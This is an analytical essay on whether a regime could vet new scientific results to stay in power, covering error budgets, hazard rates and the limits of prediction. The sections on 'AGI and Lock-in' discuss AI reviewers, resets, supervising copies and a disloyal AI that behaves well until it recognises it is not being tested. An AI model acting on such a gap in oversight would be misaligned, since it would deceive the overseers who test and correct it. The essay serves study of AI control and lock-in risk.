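# Screening New Discoveries for Threats to a Regime

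## What screening discoveries for threats to a regime would involve

Screening discoveries for threats to a regime means judging each new scientific result before it spreads and deciding whether to release, restrict or suppress it. A regime is the people or institutions that hold state power, and the rules by which they keep it. The screeners want to know a result's destabilizing potential, which is the chance that the result, alone or combined with others, weakens the regime's hold on power. Chapter 16 of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) contains a well-known fictional account, in which Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, explains to three troublemakers how his government handles science.

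Mond's "Inventions Office" holds thousands of plans for saving labour, which the government does not use. A trial of the four-hour day across Ireland had produced only unrest and heavier use of soma, the state's tranquillizer, so the Controllers see no point in more leisure. He compares science to a cookery book. Nobody may question the theory of cooking or add a recipe without permission from the head cook, a post that Mond, once a gifted physicist, now fills. He says that every discovery in pure science is "potentially subversive". This is useless as a screening rule, because it flags every discovery and so does not distinguish between them. Mond can accept this because his state wants almost nothing new from science, but a regime that wanted new results would need a much more selective test.

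A regime could avoid having to screen discoveries by stopping scientific research. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that advanced AI could keep one institution in power for millions of years, and is especially confident of this on Earth because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation. But the institution would give up growth and the chance to develop new defences. If it stops too early, it may never be able to leave the planet before the planet's end. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in a passage that Bryan Caplan discusses in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, science has almost died out except in war and police espionage, and the rulers need only match the low military technique of their rivals. That works only while every rival stagnates too, or while there are no rivals. The biologist J. B.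 S. Haldane (1924), in *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, gave two reasons to doubt that anyone would stop research: capitalists profit from it, and competing nations will not give up the advantages it brings. A world government would remove only the second reason. A regime that wants to grow, or that fears a danger it cannot yet meet, therefore has to allow research and screen the results.

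### Five steps and a cheap battery

Screening has five steps. Researchers produce a result. Screeners imagine what people could do with it, then estimate how those uses would affect the regime. Someone decides whether to release the result, and someone enforces the decision.

Suppose a chemist invents a battery that lets a village store a week of wind power for the price of a few bicycles. People have long hoped for such a battery. Haldane thought that a "cheap, foolproof, and durable storage battery" might arrive any day. Two decades later Huxley, in his essay *Science, Liberty and Peace* (1947), called an efficient battery the most desirable substitute for petroleum on political grounds, since oil lies in a few places and strong nations use it against their neighbours. Some regimes would dislike batteries because they remove this kind of leverage. In this example, the regime owns the only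 electricity grid and cuts off any district that goes on strike.

Screeners first have to learn that a discovery exists. Suppose a chemist finds a way to make batteries last longer. If the chemist works in a repair shop, or files the finding as a note on corrosion, the screeners may never look at it. If they do, they have to think of its uses. They might think of lamps and delivery vans but miss a radio transmitter that runs for a month in the hills, perhaps because the transmitter also depends on a second invention, which another office passed as harmless the year before. Checking for combinations is a great deal of work, because a thousand results make 499,500 pairs, not counting groups of three or more.

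Even if the reviewers think of villages that no longer need the grid, they still have to work out how those villages would affect the regime. Cheap light might strengthen the government by making people grateful to it, or weaken it by making the threat of a blackout empty. Much depends on engineering details. Haldane expected stored wind power to decentralize industry, yet the system he sketched used high-voltage mains, great power stations and sunken tanks of liquid hydrogen, all of which a government could seize or switch off. Huxley saw the same ambiguity in a reported Russian method for making large, cheap solar mirrors. Smallholders and village cooperatives could use them to become independent, or the people already in power could build mass-producing factories around them.

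A sound estimate can still lead to a bad decision because the people deciding have their own interests. The army wants light batteries for its radios, while the treasury wants to protect its electricity revenue. The official who approves the decision will suffer more for a revolt than for leaving a village without lamps. If they let only the army have the battery, they will need containment, which means keeping a known result from people outside an approved group. Containment can fail because soldiers sell equipment. It can also fail through independent rediscovery, since a second chemist may find the same material on their own, and guarding the first laboratory would not prevent that.

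When Huxley wrote about enforcement, he had in mind a House of Lords debate of May 1945. Lord Strabolgi had urged pooling all discoveries that competent experts considered dangerous to mankind, and others had called for inspecting laboratories. Huxley thought both ideas excellent in principle, but he also thought it quite possible that governments would refuse, or would agree and then continue their research in caves and forests with the help of their own scientists. A single world regime would have no foreign governments to monitor, but it would still have ministries and provinces with reasons to hide things.

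Small failure rates add up across the five steps. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the failures are independent, the regime stops a dangerous result only about 59% of the time.

### Topics, releases and products

A regime can intervene when researchers choose a topic, when they are ready to release a result, or when someone wants to put a product into use. In Huxley's *Brave New World*, Mond does all three. He lets scientists work only on the most immediate problems, decides which new findings to allow, and keeps finished inventions out of use. Real governments have also tried parts of this.

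Controlling research topics requires the fewest decisions and leaves no dangerous result to contain. But screeners can barely tell which topics will produce a threat, because nobody has the results yet. Huxley's example is the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wanted to know how light and magnetism work. Technicians later turned his conclusions into radio, which by the 1940s carried advertising and government propaganda that would probably have horrified him. Huxley concludes that basic research can hardly be planned, and that planning for political ends has to begin where people apply the results.

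By then the regime knows far more, and it can run a trial, as Mond's predecessors did in Ireland. But a ban on a product works best when the product needs a factory, a licence or a rare material. It does little against something cheap that people can make at home, and nothing against an idea, which needs no manufacture. Release falls in between. The reviewers have the actual result and few outsiders have seen it, but there is no evidence yet of its effects. A screening system would therefore rely mostly on review at release, and its success would depend heavily on how well the reviewers could predict those effects.

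### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A screen can miss a dangerous result by passing it as safe, or raise a false alarm by blocking a harmless one. Stricter reviewers will have fewer misses but more false alarms, and reducing both requires better judgment.

How bad the trade is depends on the base rate, the share of all results that are dangerous to the regime. Nobody knows that share, so the numbers here are hypothetical. Suppose researchers produce a million results a year, of which one in 10,000, or 100, is dangerous. A very good screen might catch 99 per cent of the dangerous results and wrongly block only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each year it would stop 99 dangerous results and miss one, but it would also block 9,999 harmless results, so fewer than one in a hundred of the blocked results would be dangerous. A regime might accept that, but it would lose 1 per cent of its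 harmless science every year, which could include a medicine or weapon it later needed.

The numbers also overstate how well the screeners would do, because they depend on someone finding out afterwards which results were dangerous, and usually nobody can. If the regime suppresses the battery, it never learns whether the villages would have rebelled, so it rarely discovers its false alarms. A, dangerous discovery that it misses may contribute to unrest only years later, when the effect is hard to separate from other causes. A political screen would therefore get very little of the correction that improves an email filter, whose users mark its mistakes.

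Sorting results into dangerous and harmless is a simplification, because the same knowledge or technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, a problem known as dual use. An overview of stable totalitarianism by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, uses the example of cryptography, which individuals use to protect themselves against surveillance and criminals use to hide from the police. For a regime, "harmful" means harmful to its own rule. It needs encryption for its own orders but fears it in the hands of dissidents, so neither release nor suppression is clearly right, and it has to try the harder policy of letting some people have it and not others. The overview also says that the implications of new technologies are very hard to predict for people who want to protect freedom, and a regime faces the same difficulty.

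### Weapons, coordination and ideas

A discovery could threaten a regime physically, by giving its opponents a weapon; organizationally, by giving them a new way to coordinate; or ideologically, by weakening the loyalty of the people the regime relies on.

Weapons look like the easiest discoveries to judge, because a reviewer can measure their cost and materials. *You and the Atom Bomb* (Orwell, 1945) proposes a rule, to which Orwell expected exceptions: ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism, while ages in which it is cheap and simple give ordinary people a chance. He put tanks and bombing planes in the first group and muskets and hand-grenades in the second. A reviewer could therefore ask how expensive and difficult a new weapon would be to make, but the answer can come late. Orwell recalls that while the atomic bomb was still a rumour, many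 people believed that almost anybody could have one once physicists had split the atom, which would have greatly weakened the state. The bomb turned out to need an industrial effort that only three or four countries could make, so its political effect depended on the cost of manufacture and not on the physics alone.

Whether a discovery will help people coordinate is harder to judge. Orwell notes that radio was supposed to bring nations together but became a means of insulating them from one another. Some methods of organizing don't come from laboratories, so screening physics papers would miss them. Huxley thought that tanks and bombers had made armed revolt hopeless, and that the one promising answer was Gandhi's satyagraha, organized non-violent resistance, which had won striking successes against governments with overwhelming force.

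An author's intentions are a poor guide to whether an idea will threaten a regime. Haldane lists Voltaire, Bentham and Marx among the wreckers of old empires and civilizations, and adds Darwin. Most biologists, he says, do not see themselves as revolutionaries; they worry about how groups of sea creatures are related and about living on their salaries.

How much each threat matters depends on how much the regime relies on people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a "dominant institution", a body with uncontested military and economic power and any number of loyal AI systems. They think it would need to control access to military capabilities, escape from its territory (above all into space) and possibly the spread of some ideas. They don't list coordination separately, presumably because a general strike would not disrupt anything if AI systems ran the power stations and the army. Ideas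 also matter much less, since the regime doesn't depend on the population's loyalty. Within the military category, they worry most about cybersecurity, because power is so centralized that a single hack might do worldwide damage. Such a regime would have less to fear from dissident writing than a human dictatorship does, but possibly more to fear from a discovery in computer science.

### When AI systems do the research

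In AI-run science, AI systems choose, carry out and write up most of the work, so the regime can judge a result before any human sees it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a possible arrangement in which AI researchers spend a long time on a problem while copies of them, which spend much less time on it, supervise and must approve every insight or design. If the regime also keeps people from doing research on their own, every discovery would go through this review. Human censors remember the dangerous results they vet, but the regime could avoid this problem with AI reviewers by resetting them to an earlier state after each case.

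These supervisors, however, are there to catch an AI researcher whose goals have drifted or who is about to do something catastrophic. Predicting how a battery will affect village politics over twenty years is a different task, and a reviewer who deliberately engages less with the work than its author did may be worse at it. The arrangement helps most with learning of results and containing them, and much less with imagining their uses and estimating their effects.

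Faster discovery also makes screening harder for the regime. According to the essay, AI will do cognitive work much faster than humans and accelerate technological progress. The regime can add AI reviewers as fast as it adds AI researchers, so reviews need not fall behind, but the number of missed threats would still grow. If output in the invented example rises a hundredfold and the screen's accuracy stays the same, the one miss a year becomes a hundred. And as long as the regime governs human beings, the political effects of a released result will unfold only as fast as people adopt things, talk and organize. Reviewers would therefore have to rule on an enormous number of new results before they learned whether they had been right about earlier ones.

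## The argument that a dominant regime could screen its science, and the errors it could afford

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case that a regime could survive its own scientific discoveries, although Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman spend only a few sentences on vetting them. Their claim is about what a dominant institution could do if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up, and they mostly leave open whether anyone would want to.

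### How a dominant institution would keep its power

Human rulers die, and their successors often have different goals. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, an institution could preserve its founders' goals by storing an AI system that has spent a long time learning them. It could start this system afresh whenever a hard case comes up. To protect the system from random damage, the institution could keep several copies and restore any that differ from the majority. The chance that damage spoils most of the copies falls exponentially as their number grows. Keeping them on different continents also protects them against fires and earthquakes.

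The AI systems that act on the stored goals have to share them. Getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals their designers intend is called the alignment problem, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would face a fairly easy version of it. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and since the institution could ban everyone else's AI, its own could be slow, expensive and thoroughly inspected. The goals of loyal systems might still drift as they learned about the world. To counter this, the institution could reset the systems often, have less-informed copies supervise the ones that have learned a lot, and decide important questions by a majority vote of many systems with slightly different backgrounds.

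The institution could even have one AI system watch each person. New technology would also threaten the institution much less than it has threatened past governments. The authors give the examples of agriculture, which led people to live in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread. They think technology changes who wins only when the competing groups start out fairly equal. They find it implausible that any invention would suit a powerless faction's values so well that the faction could overtake a coalition that is already dominant.

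This argument is persuasive for inventions that reward people in proportion to what they already have. A better factory or drone would help the institution far more than it helped a few dissidents. The argument is less persuasive for an invention that lets a small group do enormous damage cheaply, because owning the same weapon doesn't protect against it. The authors handle that danger separately, by controlling access to weapons and by spreading copies of everything important so widely that only worldwide destruction could eliminate them all. Dominance therefore narrows the reviewers' job. They can ignore most of the ways a battery might change village politics and look for results that could cause global damage or let someone build a rival power out of the institution's reach.

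Before an AI researcher started work, experiments would identify the smallest change that gave a trusted system the necessary skills, and the institution would test the result. The supervising copies have to approve "every insight or new design", but they would not have to judge the value of everything the researcher did as long as they could stop anything catastrophic. This is less demanding than predicting a discovery's political effects, but the copies would still have to recognize a potential catastrophe from a design or a proof, before anyone had built anything.

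### Doubts the authors raise themselves

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the arguments about preserving information and holding off opponents solid. They are less sure that AI systems would remain loyal, because they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

One problem the paper raises with testing AI systems applies directly to discoveries. Testers can check how a system behaves by simulating situations it might meet, but there are some they cannot construct. The factors of a very large number, for example, are easy to check and extremely hard to find. A disloyal system could behave well until it saw something like that and knew it was not in a test. The paper suggests close supervision whenever such an input appears, and tools for reading the system's internal reasoning. But a major discovery is often this kind of input, since testers who could have written it in advance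 would already have made it, and a research institute would therefore encounter such inputs all the time.

The paper warns of a worldwide hack, which could get past its proposed defence of keeping copies in many places. Those copies protect against an earthquake because it strikes one region, but if they all run the same software, a newly discovered flaw affects every one of them. The paper makes a similar point about hardware, where small errors in separate components are roughly independent but a meteor that hits a computer damages all its bits at once.

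They also worry that the institution might deliberately use less capable AI systems because their goals are more stable, leaving it vulnerable to a better system in someone else's hands. It would have to stay at the frontier of AI or forbid systems beyond its own level. Supervisors may not understand the intentions of a system much more capable than they are, or the consequences of its actions. If the institution wanted to advance, it could make each new system only slightly stronger than its testers and have several fast testers check each decision, in the hope that together they could keep up. The regime therefore most needs good reviewers in AI research, where they are also most likely to struggle to understand what they are reviewing.

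All these difficulties shrink if research stops, which is why the authors are more confident that a stagnant civilization could be stable. They put the chance that stability is possible at 20% or more for a society that has to leave the planet and last a trillion years. But by the estimate they cite, complex life on Earth has one to two billion years left, so a regime that only wants to last a million years wouldn't have to leave. It could do research for a few thousand years, build the defences it lacks and then stop. It would still need to screen discoveries during those few thousand years, which is far longer than any government has done so.

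### Controlling how people use a discovery

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom is much more pessimistic about keeping a discovery from spreading. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

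In Bostrom's main example, the physicist Leo Szilard realizes in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. To persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, Szilard has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, the dismissed physicists will wonder what the danger was, and some will work it out. Scientists abroad will find it independently. Bostrom concludes that censorship is at best a stopgap. He also rejects a general halt to invention as unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe.

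He thinks extremely effective policing could work together with a world authority that can compel every state to take part. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems watch the recordings and alert an officer if someone seems to be preparing an attack. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He thinks that with both the policing and the world authority in place, people could safely continue research even if the urn contains black balls.

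A dominant institution would already have both, so it could survive some screening errors. If a dangerous result got out, the police might still catch the first people who tried to use it. But Bostrom designed this system to prevent acts that nearly everyone opposes, such as destroying a city. A regime would also want to suppress things that many of its subjects would welcome, so it would have more people to stop and less help from their neighbours. The police would also have to know what to look for. Bostrom describes a laboratory that publishes a paper, and a blogger who explains a week later how anyone could use it for mass destruction. A reviewer who saw only the paper could reasonably have passed it, and after the blog post the authorities might have only hours or days to react.

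In the simplest version of the urn, screening is hopeless because nothing indicates a ball's colour before it is drawn. Bostrom suggests a more realistic version in which the balls have textures that give some clue to their colour, and elastic bands connect some of them, so that drawing one pulls out others. With such clues, a government can slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This is less demanding for reviewers than a permanent ban, because they could hold back a suspicious result until a defence was ready, and a wrong guess would only delay a harmless result. But they would have to guess which defence to build, and the approach would work only if nobody else found the result in the meantime.

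### Rivals, successors and estimates of the risk

Foreign rivals would make screening much harder. In his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", extracts of which were published by Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or only by accident. He thinks how long they last depends mainly on succession, because the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's. But a regime that competes with freer countries has to expose its future leaders to foreign influences that may demoralize them, or fall dangerously behind. Caplan therefore thinks the greatest political danger is movement towards world government, and the greatest technological danger is anything that helps solve succession. A regime's scientists would present the same problem as its future leaders.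 If it cut them off from foreign work, it would fall behind, and if it suppressed a useful result, a rival might use it.

Extending rulers' lives might not solve the problem on its own. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention a then unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most rulers evidently lose power for other reasons, several of which could involve a new technology.

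Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, considers which sources of change would remain in a technologically advanced world. He thinks technology could greatly reduce the change that comes from ageing, generational turnover, natural disasters and governments' limited control over events. Competition between societies seems harder to remove, in his view, but it might end if the first country to automate research gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead within a few months, if the great powers divided up space between them, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack. Karnofsky says he is far from confident in this reasoning and calls his earlier treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy".

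He was partly answering a criticism on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, that competition would continue and fill the world with beings who had to work almost all the time to survive. In the post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson also disagrees with the philosopher William MacAskill about the prospect that values will one day stop changing, partly because he thinks our descendants would eventually have to compete with aliens. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept aliens as an exception but think contact is probably billions of years away. Human rivals matter more to a regime that hopes to last a million years. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes the regime has none, but a regime with rivals could not safely suppress anything they might develop.

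Estimates of the risk differ, and they measure different things. Econlib (2008) quotes Caplan's estimate of 5% that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone tries it, and a 5% chance that they succeed, to get about 0.3%. The organization is very unsure of all three numbers, and the last is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. If success were as likely as failure, the total would be about 3%. Neither estimate draws on a study of whether a regime could screen discoveries, so they can't settle that question. Both are compatible with the claim that a dominant institution could last if someone managed to build it.

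### An error budget

A simple calculation gives an idea of how accurate the screen would have to be. Every input is illustrative, because nobody knows the real values.

The hazard rate is the probability per year that the regime falls, given that it has survived so far. If the rate is a constant *h*, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*ht*). For an even chance of lasting a million years, *h* has to be ln 2 divided by 1,000,000, or about 7 in 10 million a year, counting every cause of collapse. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or ending civilization for good. That is about 1 in a million a year, which would exceed the whole limit by itself. The paper's answer is that AI systems with their own energy supplies could survive a darkened sky or a pandemic.

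Suppose now that natural disasters, wars and coups never happen, and only missed discoveries can bring the regime down. Researchers produce 10,000 results a year, of which 1 in 100,000 is dangerous. The screen misses 1% of the dangerous ones, and 1 miss in 10 is fatal because the police and the army deal with the rest. A dangerous result then appears once every ten years on average, the screen misses one every thousand years, and a miss brings down the regime once every ten thousand. The hazard rate is 1 in 10,000 a year, which gives the regime an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. With more research and the same accuracy, it falls sooner:

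| Results a year | Dangerous results | Misses | Fatal misses | Even chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 100 decades | 1 in 10,000 years | about 6,900 years |
| 100,000 | 1 a year | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 1,000 years | about 690 years |
| 1,000,000 | 10 a year | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 100 years | about 69 years |

The regime in the top row does very well by historical standards. It has about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, long enough to count in Caplan's estimate, but practically no chance of lasting a million. For an even chance of lasting a million years, it could miss only about seven dangerous results in all that time, however much research it did. At 10,000 results a year, it would face 100,000 dangerous results over the million years, so the screen could miss only about 1 in 14,000 of them. At a million results a year, it could miss only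 about 1 in 1.4 million.

The calculation shows that a screen catching 99% of the threats, which looks excellent by ordinary standards, would be about a hundred times too weak for a regime to last a million years, even with the smallest of the three research programmes. It can't be used to predict how long a real regime would last, because the hazard rate is the product of the four inputs, and a tenfold mistake in any of them changes the answer tenfold. If 1 result in a million were dangerous, the regime in the top row would have an even chance of lasting 69,000 years, and if 1 in 1,000 were, only 69 years.

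The lower rows matter because AI may greatly speed up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and that this roughly tenfold acceleration may be an understatement. Mathematics and computer science would speed up more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments. That is bad for a dominant institution that mainly fears being hacked. But a hundred times as many results need not contain a hundred times as many threats, since many of the extra results could be minor variations on known work.

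### False alarms, combinations and extra reviewers

If the screen also blocks 1% of harmless results, a regime with 10,000 results a year loses about 100 harmless ones each year and catches one dangerous result every ten years or so. Only about 1 blocked result in 1,000 is dangerous, compared with about 1 in 100 in the earlier example, where threats were ten times as common. The regime would face constant pressure to relax the rules, especially from ministries that wanted the blocked inventions, but it could tolerate very few of the additional dangerous results that a looser screen would miss.

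Two results that are harmless on their own may be dangerous together, which the calculation so far has ignored. A year's 10,000 results make about 50 million pairs, and in later years each new result also pairs with every old one still available. Suppose that one pair in a billion is dangerous. In the first year this adds only a 5% chance of a dangerous pair. By the thousandth year there are 10 million results on file, so the year's new results form about 100 billion pairs, of which about 100 are dangerous. Most pairs are obviously unrelated, such as a corrosion test and a theorem about knots, and AI reviewers could check far more of them than people could. Still, the hazard would rise over time unless the reviewers got better at checking combinations as fast as the archive grew.

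Adding reviewers would make missed threats much rarer if the reviewers' errors were independent, meaning that a miss by one made a miss by another no more likely. Suppose two reviewers each miss 1% of dangerous results, and the regime blocks a result if either objects. With independent errors, both would miss only 1 dangerous result in 10,000. In the smallest research programme, the time the regime has an even chance of lasting would rise from 6,900 years to about 690,000, and a third reviewer would raise it to 69 million. Three reviewers with a veto each would also block about 3% of harmless results, up from 1% with one reviewer. A majority vote among the three would reduce both kinds of error to about 3 in 10,000 and give the regime an even chance of lasting roughly 230,000 years.

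All of this depends on the reviewers' errors being independent, but copies of the same AI system have the same training and tend to overlook the same things. Suppose that one in ten of the first reviewer's misses comes from a blind spot that every reviewer shares. Then 1 dangerous result in 1,000 gets past all of them, however many there are, so the hazard rate can't fall below 1 in 100,000 a year and the even-chance lifetime can't exceed about 69,000 years.

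Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest detecting changes in values by giving copies different summaries of the evidence, or the same arguments in a different order. This would probably also catch mistakes caused by a misleading summary. It would not help if none of the copies knew that villagers could use the battery to run a hidden transmitter. Reviewers built by different methods from different data would share fewer blind spots, but the institution would find it harder to trust them all. Its security depends on using thoroughly tested systems whose loyalty it understands, and it would have to test each new design and establish its loyalty separately.

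### A hazard rate that falls over time

The strongest reply to the error-budget argument is that the hazard rate need not be constant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution could begin with enough stability for a few decades, use that time to prepare for the next few centuries, and continue in this way. If the hazard rate falls fast enough, its total over all future time is finite, and the regime has a real chance of lasting forever.

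If the hazard rate starts at *h* and halves every *T* years, the total is *hT* / ln 2, and the chance of lasting forever is *e* raised to minus that total. If the rate starts at 1% a year, as in the bottom row of the table, and halves every 10 years, the total is about 0.14 and the regime has a little over an 86% chance of lasting forever. The chance falls to about 24% if the rate halves every 100 years, and to about one in two million if it halves every 1,000 years. A regime could therefore start with a poor screen and still succeed if the screen improved quickly and never stopped improving.

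One reason to expect screening to improve is that a regime could learn from near misses. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that whenever the institution noticed a mistake, it could adapt to make such mistakes less likely. In the error budget, nine misses in ten are survivable, so a regime would on average survive nine before the fatal one. But the smallest research programme has only one miss every thousand years, which is too few for learning to halve the hazard every decade or even every century. If the regime noticed every miss it survived, and each lesson halved the rate of later misses, it would still have about ten misses in a million years. Each would have a 1 in 10 chance of ending its rule, so its chance of lasting that long would be slightly better than one in three, compared with practically zero without learning. It is doubtful that a regime would notice every miss, since the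 effects of a discovery may take decades to appear.

A regime could learn faster by studying the dangerous results that it caught, since there are 99 of those for every miss. It could also run simulations or let a distant province try an invention, as Huxley's Controllers did with the four-hour day. But it would be hard to know what would otherwise have happened. Bostrom describes a case with much better evidence than a censor would have. Historians have studied the nuclear crises of the Cold War in detail, yet one estimate based on near misses gives the superpowers a less than 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war, while prominent scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was always very low. Bostrom adds that decades of openly acknowledged danger led to only limited disarmament, which he blames on the lack of an authority above the rival states. A single world regime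 would not have that problem, but it would still have to decide how close each near miss had been.

Learning also conflicts with resetting. If a reviewer returns to an earlier state after every case, what it reads can't corrupt it, but it can't learn from past cases either. The institution could collect the lessons separately, add them to a new version and test that version before using it, but each update would carry a small risk of the drift that the resets are meant to prevent.

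The regime's opponents would also be learning. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, an evolutionary psychologist argues that an AI ruler with fixed goals and methods would be like a cheetah that can't adapt to gazelles' new escape tactics, and that its subjects would eventually find a weakness. A ruler that kept adapting might survive but would not stay the same. One reply in the discussion is that multicellular organisms have kept their own cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, and another is that AI might change so fast that humans could never catch up. A regime could also keep its goal of staying in power while changing its methods, as *AGI and Lock-in* proposes, which weakens the dilemma. But the objection still undermines the assumption that the hazard falls steadily, because people who want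 to evade a screen can study which results it lets through.

Even a small permanent hazard would eventually bring the regime down. Suppose the annual hazard starts at 1% and halves every 10 years, but a blind spot shared by all the reviewers keeps it from falling below 1 in 100,000. The regime would probably survive its first century, but its chance of lasting a million years would be about 1 in 25,000.

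Technological maturity could remove that floor. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the term for the point at which all major technologies have been invented, after which no new ones can upset the regime. If the stock of dangerous discoveries is limited, the total risk depends on its size. At the same error rates as before, each discovery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the regime. The regime has about a 90% chance of surviving all of them if there are 100, about 50% if there are 690, and under 1% if there are 5,000. This partly addresses the worry about faster research, because a hundredfold acceleration would bring the regime to maturity a hundred times sooner and expose it to the same number of threats, though with much less time to learn between them.

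Nobody knows how large the stock is, or whether the regime could tell when it had run out. Bostrom defines maturity differently, as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. A society could reach that level and still invent new doctrines or new ways to organize a revolt. Such inventions would matter little to an institution with a loyal automated army, but a regime that relied on human officials would have to keep screening them.

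Earlier discoveries would also remain available after maturity. Bostrom allows that some weapons may have no adequate defence even then. If so, a regime that reached maturity after 10,000 years would have to keep those weapons from its opponents for the other 990,000, even though it had no new discoveries left to screen.

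## Arguments that the effects of new knowledge cannot be predicted

In the error budget, the regime could lower the share of threats its screen misses by trying harder. Several philosophers and social scientists have argued that some consequences of new knowledge are impossible to foresee. If they are right, the regime cannot reduce that share to zero, and missing even a small share would be enough to bring down a regime that hoped to last a million years.

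### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper rejects the idea that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict where a society is heading, as he thought Marx had tried to do. He argues in the preface that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.

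The argument depends mostly on the claim about scientific knowledge. Popper found it convincing in itself that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest argues that anyone in 1957 who had a clear idea of what the internet would be and how it would work would already have made the discovery. An article on Mises Wire, a website for free-market economics, similarly explains Popper's reasoning as the claim that predicting a piece of future knowledge means already having it.

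It seems possible to predict the outline of a discovery, though not its content. In 1924, Haldane expected the invention of a cheap storage battery and worked out some of its effects on industry without knowing the chemistry. A regime could also expect that someone will eventually invent a better way to hide messages, and prepare for it.

A screener is also in a different position from Popper's historian, because the discovery has already been made. Asking how a known battery will affect village politics doesn't require predicting future knowledge. In the same preface, Popper says that his argument leaves room for theories that predict what will happen under stated conditions, and "if villagers can buy this battery for the price of a few bicycles, they will worry less about blackouts" is a prediction of that kind. It may be false, but logic alone can't show how often such predictions are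 false, so that has to be measured.

Popper's argument affects the screen through the conditions attached to its predictions. The prediction about blackouts holds as long as nobody discovers anything else that matters, and over several decades somebody will. A reviewer who approves the battery this year can't account for a radio that nobody will think of for another twelve years. Every verdict of "safe" is therefore valid for only a limited time, which is a problem for a regime that plans to keep its archive open for thousands of years.

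The regime can address this problem when the radio comes up for review. By then the reviewers know about the battery, so they can consider the two together and block the radio. Blocking one part is enough because a dangerous combination needs all of them. But this works only if the regime has no rivals, since a foreign laboratory could supply the missing part. Even without rivals, the last part to arrive might be something the regime badly wants.

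A monopoly on research would also help by giving the regime a head start on the public. Popper claimed that no predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, but this doesn't rule out one researcher being ahead of another. If only the regime's AI systems do research, they can hold a result back for a year and explore what follows from it, so the regime already knows much of what the public will learn later. It would lose this advantage too if rivals did research. Even with a monopoly, the AI systems couldn't predict what they themselves would find the year after.

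### The uses of a screwdriver

Popper's argument doesn't rule out screening results that already exist, but the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman (2013) raises a difficulty for that too in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*. He asks the reader to name all the uses of a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a can of paint, stab an assailant or wedge a door. Tied to a stick, it can spear fish, and the owner can rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. The number of uses is indefinite, and unlike the whole numbers, they have no natural order in which to work through them. Kauffman concludes that no algorithm can list them all or, in general, find a new one.

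This argument is not quite valid as logic, because any use that can be described can be written down, and a computer could in principle print every possible string of letters, shortest first and in alphabetical order. The output would include the fish spear, along with an astronomical amount of nonsense. But nobody has a reliable way to pick out the descriptions that would work in practice, because that depends on facts about paint cans, fish and local custom. The practical conclusion therefore still holds, since reviewers who tried to examine every use of a new result would never finish.

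The facts also change as people invent things. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) gives the example of the swim bladder, a gas-filled organ that helps fish control their depth. Once lungfish existed, the swim bladder was in the "adjacent possible", Kauffman's term for what is one step away from what already exists. Once swim bladders existed, other organisms could live in them, although natural selection had not favoured the bladders for that reason. Nobody listing habitats beforehand could have included this one. *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (Kauffman, 2014) extends the point to technology and politics, where people also combine ideas and artefacts and put them to new uses.

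The economist W. Brian Arthur argues in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that new technologies are combinations of earlier ones and become components of later ones. A jet engine, for example, consists of a compressor, a combustion system and a turbine, all of which engineers had used elsewhere. Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak simulated this process with electronic circuits. Their program started with one simple logic gate, joined components at random and kept any circuit that met one of a list of needs. Complicated circuits such as adders eventually appeared. When Arthur and Polak removed the simpler needs from the list, the complicated circuits did not appear, because the program had no intermediate circuits to build on.

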